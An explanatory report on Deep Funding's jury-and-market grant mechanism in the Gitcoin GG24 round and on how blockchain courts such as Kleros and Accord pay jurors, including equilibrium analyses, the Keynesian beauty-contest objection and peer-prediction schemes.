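In late 2025 the organisers tested two ways to extend the jurors' verdicts on 45 core repositories. One was a contest with 30 entries, won by the model that best matched the jury's verdicts. The other was a prediction market, where traders and model builders bet more than $10,000 on what the jurors would say. The round's operators report that of the ten model builders they subsidised to trade, five made a profit and three made a minor loss. They don't give results for the other two. Ten builders are too few to show whether the profits came from better models or luck.

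The operators give inconsistent accounts of what happened to the money. They write that the winning model's weights divided funds among the 45 repositories, but also call the later Gitcoin round the first use of deep funding to distribute money.

Yeung and colleagues moved to a market for several reasons. A contestant can enter many models and collect a prize for whichever happens to fit, but a trader has to put money on each bet. Traders can also stick to the projects they know, whereas a contestant has to weight every one. *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, the proposal for the Gitcoin round, adds that weights from a one-off round go out of date, while a market can keep updating them.

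Each core project has a token that pays out according to the weight the jurors eventually give the project. A trader who expects the jurors to give a project 5% of the credit should buy its token if it costs 3 cents. In the originality markets, traders buy an "UP" token if they think the score is too low and a "DOWN" token if they think it is too high. A third set of markets divides each project's remaining credit among its dependencies. The jurors don't have to evaluate every project's originality or dependencies, and traders don't know in advance which ones the jurors will evaluate.

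Yeung and colleagues also hope that the market will correct the jurors' errors. They write the jurors' average estimate as *w* + *b*, where *w* is the project's true weight, which nobody can measure, and *b* is the jurors' bias. Traders who know the bias will push the price towards *w* + *b*, while those who don't can only aim for *w*. The organisers might therefore choose jurors late or hide their identities, so that traders can't learn the bias.

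However, the organisers published jurors' past comparisons and reasons so people could build models. Contestants used them to learn what jurors liked, which makes the market more likely to reproduce the bias.

### The $350,000 Gitcoin round

Gitcoin runs grant rounds for open-source software. Its 24th round, GG24, set aside $350,000 for deep funding. The operators carried over 44 repositories from the trial without further checks and collected 201 new candidates. The winning model from the trial picked the top 80, and the operators then removed inactive projects and those that described themselves as apps, which left 53. They also added their own Deep Funding repository so the mechanism could help fund itself, bringing the total to 98. Grow the Pie missed out this time because its code is spread over three repositories, none of which was good enough to qualify alone.

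The operators explain the payments using the example of go-ethereum, a leading Ethereum client. If the market gave it a weight of 10%, it would be due $35,000. With an originality score of 80%, it would keep $28,000 of that and pass $7,000 to its dependencies. Its actual weight when they wrote was 3.1%, which would earn it about $10,900 before it paid its dependencies.

The operators argue that cheating makes the market stronger. If a project buys its own UP tokens until the market price implies 100% originality, and the jurors later rate it at 80%, the project loses money to the people who bet against it.

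That argument is incomplete because a project also gains grant money when its weight rises. Each percentage point of weight in the market for core projects is worth $3,500, and model builders had placed only about $1,500 in trades when the operators wrote. A project that could raise its weight by one point by buying $500 of tokens would gain $3,000 overall, even if the tokens became worthless. The participant's *Deep Funding* notes raise the possibility that this could make last-minute manipulation profitable. Gitcoin's rules provide some protection by allowing an evaluator's judgement to override the market price if organisers suspect manipulation or see high volatility.

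Prices also depend on how much money the organisers put into the market so that traders always have someone to trade with. They put in about $44,000 during the trial and got about $38,000 back. The operators say that prices hardly move if this amount is too large and swing wildly if it is too small. The amount could therefore change a project's grant, even though it has nothing to do with the project's value.

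GG24 opened the jury to anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account. The operators reported about 500 evaluations from 50 people, and Gitcoin gives the same figures. A three-person "meta jury" selects the evaluations with strong rationales, and only those will settle the bets. Its members are Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, and Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson of the Dev Tools Guild, which had some of its repositories in the trial. The operators describe the committee as a stopgap and acknowledge that it "holds significant power".

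### A better tool, but few volunteers

Niemerg built a new tool, Verdict, for the GG24 jurors. Jurors first choose the three repositories they consider most valuable, then get seven others at random. They can swap any of the seven for another random one. This produces more data on the projects likely to receive the most money. Some jurors felt anxious because they thought they needed to know all 98 repositories, and others were annoyed that they couldn't choose the other seven themselves.

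For each comparison, Verdict shows an AI-written summary of both projects. Jurors praised this feature more than any other, and several judged pairs they might otherwise have skipped. Verdict also shows which project an AI model would choose, by what ratio and why. Niemerg wanted to give jurors a reference point they could disagree with.

An existing ranking of the projects influenced the AI's help. Niemerg gave the model that wrote the summaries each project's place in that ranking, so that the language would match the project's importance. The model that made the suggestions had instructions to depart from the ranking less than 10% of the time. Niemerg had also tried simulating ten of the jurors, but the simulations tended to pick whichever option came first and to answer "five times" regardless of the projects.

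Dependencies needed a different approach, because in the pilot maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) had to compare important libraries with formatting packages and testing tools. For GG24, an AI agent searched each project's code to find out which dependencies it really used, at a cost of about $10 to $15. Maintainers then received a table of prefilled weights and corrected the ones they disagreed with. They might change four to seven numbers instead of scanning perhaps 70 dependencies. Several maintainers said the AI had correctly found the three to five most critical dependencies. One gave a dependency much more weight because of its role in upcoming work that the AI had no information about.

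Verdict launched publicly in December 2025, and Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation shared the announcement. After about three months, it had about 50 logins, and only roughly 20 jurors had completed all the steps. The "50 evaluators" in the operators' account may therefore include many who stopped partway. Most of the data came from people Mehta had contacted personally, and nearly all the data on dependencies came from sessions where Mehta guided a maintainer in person or on a call.

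Niemerg concluded that the main constraint was motivation rather than the interface. The sources of the data support this, since a better tool and a widely shared announcement still brought in few strangers. But one of the jurors' most common complaints was about logging in, which could take ten seconds and didn't work for people without an ENS name, so some willing jurors may never have logged in. Recruitment was also slightly faster than before, with 20 jurors in three months compared with 45 in nine.

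### How the models compared with the jury

The GG24 model contest had three levels, for core projects, originality and dependencies. At the first level, an entry's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its weights and the jury's. Half of this score is the share of the money that would go to different projects if the entry's weights replaced the jury's. The scores below come from two contestants, Achankun and Ash, who described their methods in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

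| Entry | Public score | Money that would go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Achankun's baseline from trial data | 0.4297 | 21% |
| Ash's copy of the market prices | 0.3879 | 19% |
| Achankun's best model before the jury's weights came out | 0.2555 | 13% |
| Ash's best model before the jury's weights came out | 0.2504 | 13% |
| Achankun's copy of the jury's weights | almost 0 | almost none |

The models did better than the market, but some of the improvement may come from fitting the public leaderboard, because contestants could submit repeatedly and adjust their weights after seeing each score. Achankun made 62 submissions. The jury data behind the leaderboard also grew during the contest, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable.

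On June 3, 2026, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. Achankun copied them, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing and went to the top of the leaderboard with an almost perfect score. Using that entry to distribute money would leave nearly half the projects with next to nothing. The organisers held back some jury data for the final ranking, which should expose this sort of entry.

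They also released 171 comparisons covering 59 repositories. Ash found that these comparisons alone could be used to reproduce the 50 published weights almost exactly. Contestants had to guess for the remaining 39 repositories, using AI models, earlier data or their own knowledge.

Contestants learned something about what the jurors valued. Anas, who entered the first level as well as the third, calculated how central each repository was in the dependency graph and found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's weights. The jurors gave high weights to clients and technical specifications, which other software doesn't depend on in the graph. Ash found that language models "often understood the story but missed the magnitude". The models overvalued some clients because the category sounded important, while jurors paid more attention to how many people used each client and how hard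 it would be to replace.

At the third level, contestants had jury weights for the dependencies of only three projects, 162 weights in all. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, started from the weights that Verdict had filled in for maintainers, assuming that most maintainers would change only a few. Another contestant trained a model on 45 features and found that the ranking in Verdict's AI weights was by far the most useful. Either the AI was good at the task or its weights influenced the maintainers, but we can't determine which from these results.

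The maintainers did make substantial changes, however. Anas measured a total error of 1.037 for the AI's weights across the three projects, so maintainers moved about 17% of an average project's money. Ash's Level III model gave 7% of one project's credit to a library for creating cryptographic keys, because the library looked important on every measure. The project used it only once, during setup, and the jury gave it 0.02%.

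The first level closed on June 19, 2026. A contestant who posted afterwards was still waiting for the final ranking. The operators planned to settle the bets and decide the grants only after the next Gitcoin round, GG25. The June results are therefore contest scores, not payments, and they don't show how well the $350,000 will be spent.

In the *Deep Funding* notes, the participant asks how anyone would recognise success. A model can match the jury perfectly and still fund the wrong projects if the jury is wrong. The participant also asks why the organisers don't use the jurors' comparisons to pay projects directly, without a market. This objection is strong for the 98 core projects, because the released comparisons already covered 59 of them and a few hundred more comparisons could cover the rest. Models and markets make more sense for the 3,677 dependency weights, which are too many for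 a small group of volunteers to judge, but contestants also had the least jury data for testing their models on those weights.

### Should projects have to serve on the jury?

To address the shortage of jurors, Niemerg proposes that each of the 98 repositories receive money only after at least one person associated with it completes the evaluation. Niemerg considers this fair because projects that benefit from the mechanism should contribute to it, and points out that maintainers know their own software best.

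The operators ask each evaluator for ten comparisons of core projects, so 98 people would make 980, almost five times the 200 or so they had collected by the time they reported on the round.

But every juror would then have a financial interest in the outcome. The fund is fixed, so a project that gains a percentage point takes $3,500 from the others. A maintainer who compares their own project with a rival can gain by exaggerating, and the trial showed how much one person's extreme ratios can move the weights. The organisers could stop jurors from judging their own projects, because comparing two other projects mostly moves money between those two and has little effect on the juror's own grant. Two maintainers could still agree to favour each other's projects, and the meta jury would struggle to tell this from honest praise.

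The conflict of interest is worst when maintainers judge how original their own project is. A maintainer who says it is 100% original keeps the entire grant, and the developers of its dependencies get nothing, so outsiders should judge originality. Maintainers' knowledge is most useful for deciding how to split the remainder among their dependencies, and they have much less to gain from that decision unless they also work on one of them. A service requirement limited to that split would keep most of the benefit.

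Compulsory jurors may also be careless. Someone who only wants to unlock a grant can accept the weights that Verdict has already filled in and type a plausible reason. The rule would also mean that projects have to take part to receive money, and the participant's notes list not having to do so as a desirable property of Deep Funding. A volunteer who maintains an important library but has no interest in Ethereum's grant rounds could lose the money for not filling in a form. The same notes suggest rewarding maintainers for their comparisons instead, which would give them a reason to serve without putting their grants at risk. They would still have the same stake in the result.

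## How does a blockchain court draw a jury and reach a ruling?

Blockchain courts pay their jurors, unlike Deep Funding, which relied on volunteers and struggled to find enough. Candidates deposit money, and a lottery picks jurors from among them for each dispute. Jurors whose votes match the final ruling earn a fee plus part of the deposits of jurors whose votes don't.

Kleros, a court on Ethereum, introduced this procedure. *Kleros* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019) gives the example of a French entrepreneur who hires a programmer in Guatemala to build a website and is unhappy with the result. The dispute is over a couple of hundred dollars, too little to hire a lawyer. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, holds the payment. It can send the money to either of them but can't judge a website, so Kleros jurors decide whether to refund the entrepreneur, pay the programmer or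 allow another week. Fabian Schuh's *Accord* adapts the procedure to Solana, another blockchain.

### One dispute, from filing to payment

Schuh explains the steps with an invented case. A client has put 2,000 USDC (each token is worth about a dollar) into an escrow program, which holds the money until a freelance developer finishes a job. The client says the developer didn't deliver, and the developer disagrees. The jurors must choose between "release" and "refund".

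Filing the dispute costs 20 USDC. The court pays three jurors 5 USDC each from this fee and sets aside the remaining 5 USDC as a possible reward for a successful appeal. It also records a hash of the evidence, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files.

The court then draws the jury from a pool for web development disputes. Everyone in the pool has staked at least 1,000 units of a token chosen by the pool's creator. An outside service supplies a random number, with a proof that it didn't rig the number. Someone who holds 2% of the pool's stake has roughly a 2% chance of getting each seat. If every account had the same chance, one person could open thousands of accounts and fill most juries.

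An operator sends the evidence to the three jurors in encrypted form, and they check it against the hash. The operator can read or withhold the files, but can't swap them without the jurors noticing. A filer who doesn't trust the operator can send the files directly to the jurors.

Jurors vote by commit-reveal. Each juror first submits a hash of their vote, a secret random number called a salt, and the key that identifies their account. Without the salt, anyone could hash "release" and "refund" and see which one matched. The key stops jurors from copying someone else's hash and submitting it as their own. Once all the hashes are in, or time runs out, the jurors reveal their votes and salts, and the program checks them against the hashes. Jurors who fail to reveal lose as much stake as those who vote against the final ruling. If fewer than two of the three jurors reveal, or the vote is tied,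 the court draws a new panel. By default, after three failed attempts it returns the fees without a ruling.

In Schuh's example, two jurors vote for a refund and one for release. Nobody appeals within 72 hours, so the ruling becomes final. The two jurors in the majority each receive 7 USDC, half of the 15 USDC, rounded down. The dissenter loses 200 units of stake, and the other two get 100 each. The escrow program reads the ruling and returns the 2,000 USDC to the client. The filer gets back the 5 USDC set aside for appeals, so the case costs 15 USDC plus transaction fees. The case takes about four days.

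A real court can take longer. Kleros's Humanity Court decides whether entries in a register belong to real, distinct people. According to its guide for jurors, the evidence, voting and appeal stages take about two weeks in total on Ethereum and about a week on Gnosis Chain, a cheaper network. Jurors on Gnosis Chain must stake 1,200 PNK, the Kleros token, and earn about $6 for each vote that matches the final ruling.

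The guide doesn't list a stage for sealed votes. According to Kleros' *What happens during a dispute?*, courts without hidden votes skip this stage. Skipping it saves jurors a step but lets them see how others have voted. Lesaege and colleagues think this may be acceptable when little is at stake, because a juror who copies the majority will still lose money if an appeal overturns the majority's ruling.

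### Why pay jurors for agreeing?

The program can only base jurors' pay on how their votes compare, because it can't check whether the developer delivered the work. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) proposed an oracle that would use such comparisons to report facts like the price of ether (Ethereum's currency) or the temperature in Berlin. People submit sealed answers and then reveal them. The program sorts the answers and rewards everyone whose answer falls in the middle half. Buterin's basic scheme had no penalty for the others, but Kleros and Accord both added one.

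Buterin also suggested having one computer do a large calculation and SchellingCoin participants check a random 1% of it.

The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. In Buterin's example, two prisoners in separate rooms will go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Picking at random, they would match one time in eight. But one of the numbers is 100,000, and most people choose it because they expect the other prisoner to choose it too. Buterin argues that the truth stands out in the same way, because witnesses questioned separately can easily agree by telling the truth but would struggle to settle on the same lie.

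People don't always find the same answer obvious, though. Schelling asked where and when to meet a stranger in New York. Lesaege and colleagues say the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, while a 2026 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs suggests that many people would choose noon in Times Square. Jurors could also disagree about what counts as a finished website. Lesaege and colleagues accept that honest jurors will sometimes lose money on such cases, but think the court can still work if those jurors earn more than they lose overall.

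*Accord* gives the expected payoff from voting for an option as:

*p* × (fee + share) − (1 − *p*) × penalty

Here *p* is the chance that the option becomes the final ruling, and the share is what the juror receives from other jurors' penalties. The payoff rises with *p*, so jurors do best to vote for the option they think is most likely to win.

Converting the example to dollars requires a price for the staked token. Schuh suggests a penalty of two to ten times the fee per juror, which would make each token worth between 5 and 25 cents. At 10 cents, the penalty is $20 and the share is $10. A juror who thinks "refund" has an 80% chance of winning can expect to make 0.8 × $17 − 0.2 × $20 = $9.60 by voting for it, and to lose $12.60 by voting for "release".

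This formula rewards jurors for predicting the ruling, which isn't necessarily the truth. The two coincide if jurors expect one another to recognise the truth. Suppose a juror knows the right answer and thinks each of the other two has a 70% chance of voting for it, independently of the other. If nobody appeals, the payoffs are:

| Other two jurors | Chance | Juror votes for the right answer | Juror votes for the wrong answer |
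|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | $5 | −$20 |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | $17 | $17 |
| Both wrong | 9% | −$20 | $5 |
| **Average** | | **$7.79** | **−$2.21** |

The juror earns only $5 when all three agree, because the jurors split the fees three ways and nobody pays a penalty. Voting for the right answer is still worth $10 more on average than voting for the wrong one. If the other jurors were 50% likely to be right, both votes would be worth $4.75, and below 50% the wrong answer would pay better. The argument therefore holds only if jurors believe that the others are more likely to be right than wrong.

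It also assumes that nobody changes the payoffs from outside, for example by offering bribes. After the researcher Andrew Miller devised a bribery attack on SchellingCoin, *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) called the assumption that people would answer honestly in such a game "new and untested".

### Appeals and the final ruling

If the developer in Schuh's example thinks the jurors got it wrong, they can pay for a panel of seven. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, up to a limit of 31. The appellant pays the new jurors' fees, a bond of the same size and 5 USDC towards the reward for successful appeals. The bond comes back when the dispute ends. With fees of 5 USDC per juror, the costs are:

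| Stage | Jurors | Payment | Refundable bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 3 | 20 USDC | none |
| First appeal | 7 | 75 USDC | 35 USDC |
| Second appeal | 15 | 155 USDC | 75 USDC |
| Third appeal | 31 | 315 USDC | 155 USDC |

Appellants who change the result can share in the reward if their panel's verdict becomes the final ruling. But the reward totals only 20 USDC after three appeals, so the main reason to appeal is the money in dispute. The third appeal costs 160 USDC once the bond is returned. With 2,000 USDC at stake, it is worth paying for if the developer has at least about an 8% chance of winning. With 200 USDC at stake, the developer would need at least about an 80% chance, so small disputes will usually end early.

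The final ruling determines what jurors earn in every round. Suppose the developer appeals, the seven new jurors choose "release" and the client does not appeal that ruling. The lone dissenter on the first panel then receives all 15 USDC of that panel's fees and 400 units of stake, while the two majority jurors lose 200 units each. *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

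First-round jurors therefore have a reason to predict what a larger panel would decide instead of what their two fellow jurors think. They can't coordinate with that panel because the court hasn't drawn it yet. As Lesaege and colleagues point out, this partly recreates Schelling's examples, in which people can't communicate. The incentive is weaker in a 200 USDC dispute, where jurors know that an appeal all the way to 31 jurors is unlikely. Accord also weakens it for unanimous panels, because if every juror on a panel turns out to be wrong, the fees and penalties go back to the jurors who revealed their votes.

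Kleros also doubles the panel and adds one juror on each appeal, but after enough appeals it moves the case to a more general court. Its courts form a tree with the General Court at the top, and jurors who stake in a specialised court also stake in the courts above it. The higher courts have more jurors, who may know less about the subject. In a dispute about a Korean translation, for example, most jurors may not speak Korean. Under the General Court's policy, jurors should uphold the lower court's ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack.

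Kleros has several ways to pay for appeals. In one, both sides must deposit money, and a side that doesn't loses by default. Outsiders can pay for a side they expect to win and take a share of the other side's deposit if they are right. This helps people with a good case but little money, if someone else is confident enough to back them.

### Where Kleros and Accord differ

Kleros picks jurors by drawing from the tokens they stake, so one person can fill several seats. In an example from the 2019 paper, six people stake a total of 10,000 tokens and the court draws five. Two belong to the same person, who gets two votes and can win or lose twice as much. Accord gives each account at most one seat per panel and draws again if the same account comes up twice.

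Accord limits each account to one seat on a jury, but people can get around this by opening more accounts. Someone with 40% of the stake in a Kleros court, which can draw the same account more than once, has about a 35% chance of filling at least two of three seats. In Accord, that person could fill only one seat from a single account, but could get back to roughly 35% by splitting the stake among many accounts. Lesaege and colleagues allow repeat draws in Kleros because a limit per account would favour people who split their tokens. Accord lets a pool require credentials, such as proof that each juror is a different person, which makes the limit harder to evade.

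The courts also use different tokens. Jurors in every Kleros court stake PNK, so someone who bought most of the staked PNK could control the General Court and, through appeals, every court below it. Kleros pays its fees in other currencies, such as ether, although *Accord* describes PNK as its token for both stakes and fees. In Accord, the creator of each pool chooses one token for stakes and another for fees. A pool for dental disputes could take a professional society's token as stake and pay jurors in USDC. Capturing one pool doesn't give an attacker control of the others, though a small pool may be cheap to capture.

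Jurors in Accord can also vote for a number instead of choosing between options, and the median vote becomes the ruling. This would suit the foundation from earlier sections, whose jurors score grant applications from 0 to 100. By default, a vote matches the ruling if it is within 1% of it. If the library's final score were 74, a juror who voted 73 would lose stake, so the foundation would need to set a wider margin.

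If someone bought a majority of PNK, the last resort would be a fork, which splits the court and its token into two versions. Under the plan in the 2021 Kleros paper, all PNK holders could vote after the last possible appeal. Those who rejected the result could move to a version of Kleros where another answer had won, and say how much support that version would need before they joined it. The attacker would still win the case but might be left with tokens that nobody wanted. *Accord*, whose own system has no fork, lists this one as Kleros' defence against a majority attack. But according to the 2021 paper, no formal mechanism for it existed yet, so Kleros users could only copy the court and persuade others to switch.

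In its May 2026 development update, Kleros (2026) reported that it had started work on the specification for a forking court and was still simplifying the programs behind version 2.0 and maintaining the original court. Version 2.0 has been in public testing since November 2024 on Arbitrum One, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. The test version is open to existing jurors, people who tried earlier test versions and people on Kleros's register of humans, according to its review of the previous year (Kleros, 2026). It had reached 100 cases by September 2025 (Kleros, 2025).

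Accord is at an earlier stage. Schuh has built two applications for it, an escrow program and a list whose entries people can challenge, and plans to make the court's code unchangeable once outsiders have audited it. The paper tests the jury draw in a simulation but reports no disputes decided by real jurors.

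## When does paying jurors to agree fail?

Blockchain courts pay jurors for agreeing because a flat fee gives jurors who care only about money no reason to read the evidence. If the fee is $5 whatever the verdict, an hour of reading earns them nothing extra. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, points out that a panel of such jurors is no better than a coin toss. Paying for agreement gives jurors a reason to read the evidence only if reading it helps them predict the other votes, and it produces correct rulings only if those votes tend towards the truth.

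### When is effort worth it?

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022) modelled this problem mathematically in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*. A jury votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and the majority decides. The jurors don't talk to each other and don't care who wins. Each chooses an amount of effort *x*, measured in the same units as their pay, and then forms an opinion.

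With no effort, the opinion is right half the time. A well-informed juror gets better with effort, for example according to this formula:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ½*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>

A misinformed juror, such as someone who trusts a bad source, becomes less accurate with more effort. After *x* units of effort, their chance of being right is only ½*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. With one unit of effort, a well-informed juror has an 82% chance of being right and a misinformed juror has an 18% chance.

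A juror's pay depends on the share of jurors who voted the same way. Let *Q* be the extra pay a juror can expect for voting for the right answer instead of the wrong one, given how the others vote. A well-informed juror keeps working until *f*′(*x*) × *Q* = 1, the point where a little more effort raises their expected pay by only as much as it costs. In this example *f*′(0) is ½, so nobody works unless *Q* is above 2. If *Q* is 6, the juror puts in about 1.1 units of effort and has an 83% chance of being right.

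Jurors don't know whether they are well-informed, but they can compare their own opinions on past cases with the rulings. If they usually disagreed with the rulings, they do best by voting against their own opinion.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach then looked for equilibria, which are situations where no juror can gain by changing only their own behaviour. They proved two discouraging results that hold for any payments of this kind:

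- **No effort by anyone is always an equilibrium.** If everyone else votes at random, *Q* is zero. Studying the evidence can't help a juror predict coin flips, so nobody has a reason to start.
- **Every equilibrium has a mirror image.** Suppose the jurors' strategies give a 90% chance of a correct ruling. If every juror did the same work but cast the opposite vote, they would agree just as often and earn just as much, and the ruling would have a 90% chance of being wrong. The program that pays them sees only how many votes match, so it can't tell these situations apart.

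Paying jurors to agree can fail when they share a misconception, because the program would pay them just as much as if they were right. A whole jury deliberately voting against the evidence is harder to imagine.

### What the right payments can rescue

Good rulings are still possible if jurors are well-informed on average and start by making some effort and voting honestly. Early votes then lean towards the truth, and later jurors earn more by following the evidence. Even misinformed jurors help if they learn to vote against their own opinions, but expecting this is optimistic, because someone who keeps losing money may be more likely to quit than to conclude that they are reliably wrong.

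For a jury whose members differ only in being well-informed or misinformed, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach showed how to calculate the lowest payments that support an equilibrium where a chosen share of jurors vote correctly on average. At 75%, a jury of 100 would almost never rule wrongly, but a jury of three, the usual size of a first panel in Accord, would do so about 16% of the time.

An equilibrium can exist without jurors ever reaching it, so the researchers also simulated juries of 100. At first, all jurors made the same effort and voted honestly. In each of the next 50 rounds, they learned how the others had just voted and chose whatever would have paid best given those votes.

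When each juror in the majority earned a fixed reward and the rest earned nothing, rulings were mostly random for rewards up to about 2.5. Above that level, juries with enough well-informed members almost always found the truth, while those with too few almost always got it wrong. Higher pay therefore made badly informed juries more reliably wrong. A scheme where the majority shared a reward and the minority shared an equal loss showed a similar pattern, with the threshold at a total reward of about 60.

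Even with a reward of 3, which was high enough to work, rulings were mostly random if jurors began by making very little effort.

The cheapest payments were sometimes unstable. When the target was 75% correct votes and about half the jurors were well-informed, the jury drifted back to making almost no effort. The payments hardly changed when the vote was close, so jurors had little reason to work, which made the next vote even closer. Treating the target as a minimum instead of requiring an exact match gave good results for every target when more than 75% of jurors were well-informed.

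A court would struggle to apply these thresholds because they depend on how burdensome effort is for its jurors and how much it helps them judge. If the court set the reward too low, its rulings would be random, and it might not notice.

### Always voting for the usual answer

In the model, a juror who does no work votes at random. Real jurors who do no work can often do better by always giving the most common answer. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* reports that "Reject" won around 85% of disputes over entries in its register of humans, so a juror who voted "Reject" every time without looking at the evidence would usually earn the fee.

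If the usual answer wins a share *t* of cases, this strategy loses money only if the penalty is more than *t* / (1 − *t*) times the reward. At 85%, the penalty must exceed about 5.7 times the reward, or $34 for a vote that earns $6. At 95%, it must exceed 19 times the reward. Penalties that large also deter careful jurors, who will sometimes lose too.

Kleros considered paying jurors more for correct answers that are uncommon. In its example, one answer wins 95% of the time and careful jurors are right 99% of the time. If reading a case takes $10 worth of effort, a juror would get $5 for a correct common answer and about $108 for a correct rare one. The average cost is about $10 per juror, but the court would need to save money from ordinary cases to pay for the rare ones, and those savings could attract attackers.

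### The beauty-contest objection

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared financial markets to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the most beautiful faces from a set of photographs. Readers can win only by picking the most popular faces, so they have to think about each other's tastes. *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (2019) uses a common formal version of the contest, which rewards players partly for being close to the other players' guesses and partly for being close to the truth. A blockchain court pays jurors only for being close to the other jurors' votes.

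Hochgürtel's *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026), written with the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller, applies this objection to Kleros. The paper argues that jurors often have no obvious answer to converge on, since parties would usually settle an obvious case. But a fraudster may dispute an obvious case in the hope that the other side gives up. The paper's objection about "phony focal points" is harder to answer. If jurors believe that most of the others share a prejudice or a mistake, they have a reason to vote for it, and the result can be "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong".

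Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, not Philadelphia, and a user disputes this. Only a third of a group of MIT students knew that it wasn't Philadelphia, according to an interview with the researcher John McCoy reported by RetailWire.

A juror may know that the correct answer is Harrisburg but think each of the other two jurors has a one-in-three chance of voting for it. With the payments from the earlier Accord example ($5 fees and a $20 penalty), this juror would on average lose 78 cents by voting for Harrisburg and earn $7.56 by voting for Philadelphia, and so does better by helping to overrule the correct answer.

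Kleros and its supporters have several replies, which work to different degrees in this case.

Appealing to a larger panel makes a wrong verdict more likely when jurors are more often wrong than right, as *Accord* acknowledges. If each juror independently has a one-in-three chance of being right and votes honestly, the chance of a correct majority falls from 26% with three jurors to 17% with seven, 9% with 15 and under 3% with 31. An appeal helps if it brings in better evidence, such as a page from the state government's website. But someone has to pay for the appeal, and people keep some misconceptions even after reading the evidence carefully.

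Abeer Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, notes in a reply to an earlier critic that jurors can publish their analyses and have set up chat groups to debate cases. One person who knows about Harrisburg could therefore correct everyone else. However, jurors can also learn from these chats which answer is popular, and they still earn more by joining the majority.

A court could have a written policy that tells jurors to check factual claims against official sources. An informed juror could then expect the others to look up the capital, so voting for Harrisburg would become the safe choice. This is the most convincing reply to the Philadelphia case, but it works only if the policy's author foresaw that kind of question. If the policy contains a mistake, jurors earn money by applying it.

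A precedent for Harrisburg would help later jurors coordinate on the truth. But a first panel of three would have a 74% chance of choosing Philadelphia. If it did, later jurors would have a reason to follow that ruling even if they knew it was wrong, because they would expect others to follow it.

When jurors are paid to agree, one who knows more than the others about a particular subject will keep losing money on it. Kleros's designers expect honest jurors to come out ahead overall despite such losses, which is reasonable for jurors who lose only occasionally. Sharma accepts that a juror acting in good faith may be right when the crowd is wrong, but argues that every legal system has this problem and that critics haven't produced evidence of unjust rulings. However, an ordinary judge who dissents doesn't pay a fine.

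### Paying for surprising agreement

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to others' answers, without using a known correct answer. Paying for agreement is the crudest version. More refined versions try to protect an informed minority, often by also asking people to predict how others will answer.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 33 of 100 jurors say Harrisburg. They know that few people know this, and predict that 25% of jurors will agree with them. The other 67 predict that only 10% will say Harrisburg. Harrisburg wins because its 33% share is well above the average prediction of about 15%.

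This method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests that included state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices, according to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. It needs a minority that knows the answer and realises that others don't. Jurors who assess an unfamiliar kind of AI output may have no idea how others will vote. On a question of value, an unexpectedly popular opinion isn't necessarily a better one.

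The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, uses such predictions to set people's pay. In a later version that Kleros describes, the program pairs each juror with another. If their votes match, the juror earns 1 divided by the share of votes that the partner predicted for that answer. Jurors also earn a reward for accurate predictions, which doesn't depend on their own vote.

With the predictions above, jurors can expect these scores for their votes:

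| | Votes for Philadelphia | Votes for Harrisburg |
|---|---|---|
| Juror who believes it is Philadelphia | 0.90 × 1/0.90 = 1.00 | 0.10 × 1/0.25 = 0.40 |
| Juror who knows it is Harrisburg | 0.75 × 1/0.90 = 0.83 | 0.25 × 1/0.25 = 1.00 |

Each juror does best by voting honestly. The informed juror expects to match only a quarter of the others by voting for Harrisburg, but a match on Harrisburg earns 4 points, while a match on Philadelphia earns only 1.11.

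Two colluding jurors can exploit peer prediction. In Kleros's example, they expect 33% of honest jurors to choose an answer, but both vote for it and predict that only 10% will. If the program pairs them, they score 10 instead of about 3. The two jurors could also be one person with two accounts. Kleros therefore suggests using peer prediction only in early rounds, with ordinary payments on appeal.

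It also presents a scheme that reduces a juror's penalty if the other jurors predicted a lot of support for the losing answer. In its example, honest jurors faced a near-maximum penalty in 0.9% of cases, compared with 5% under the usual rule, and a reduced penalty in another 4%.

AI creates a further problem for peer prediction because jurors can all ask a chatbot and agree without reading the case. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on summarisation tasks. To catch such workers, organisers first have a model answer the questions. They then give a worker points for agreeing with a colleague on the same question, and subtract points for agreeing with the colleague's answer to a different question that the model answered the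 same way. A worker who only copies the model agrees about as often in both comparisons, so their score is close to zero.

The researchers tested this by adding simulated cheaters to real data. When the task was to compare two AI answers, a real worker had an 85% chance of outscoring a cheater, up from 70% without the organisers' model. For labelling toxic comments, the chance rose only from 89% to 91%. The method worked best when organisers used the same model as the cheaters, and it can miss someone who does the work and then strategically mixes in a model's answers. Jurors judging AI outputs may copy from the same model that produced them, so even a unanimous verdict might only reflect that model's assessment of its own outputs.

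### Checking jurors against trusted answers

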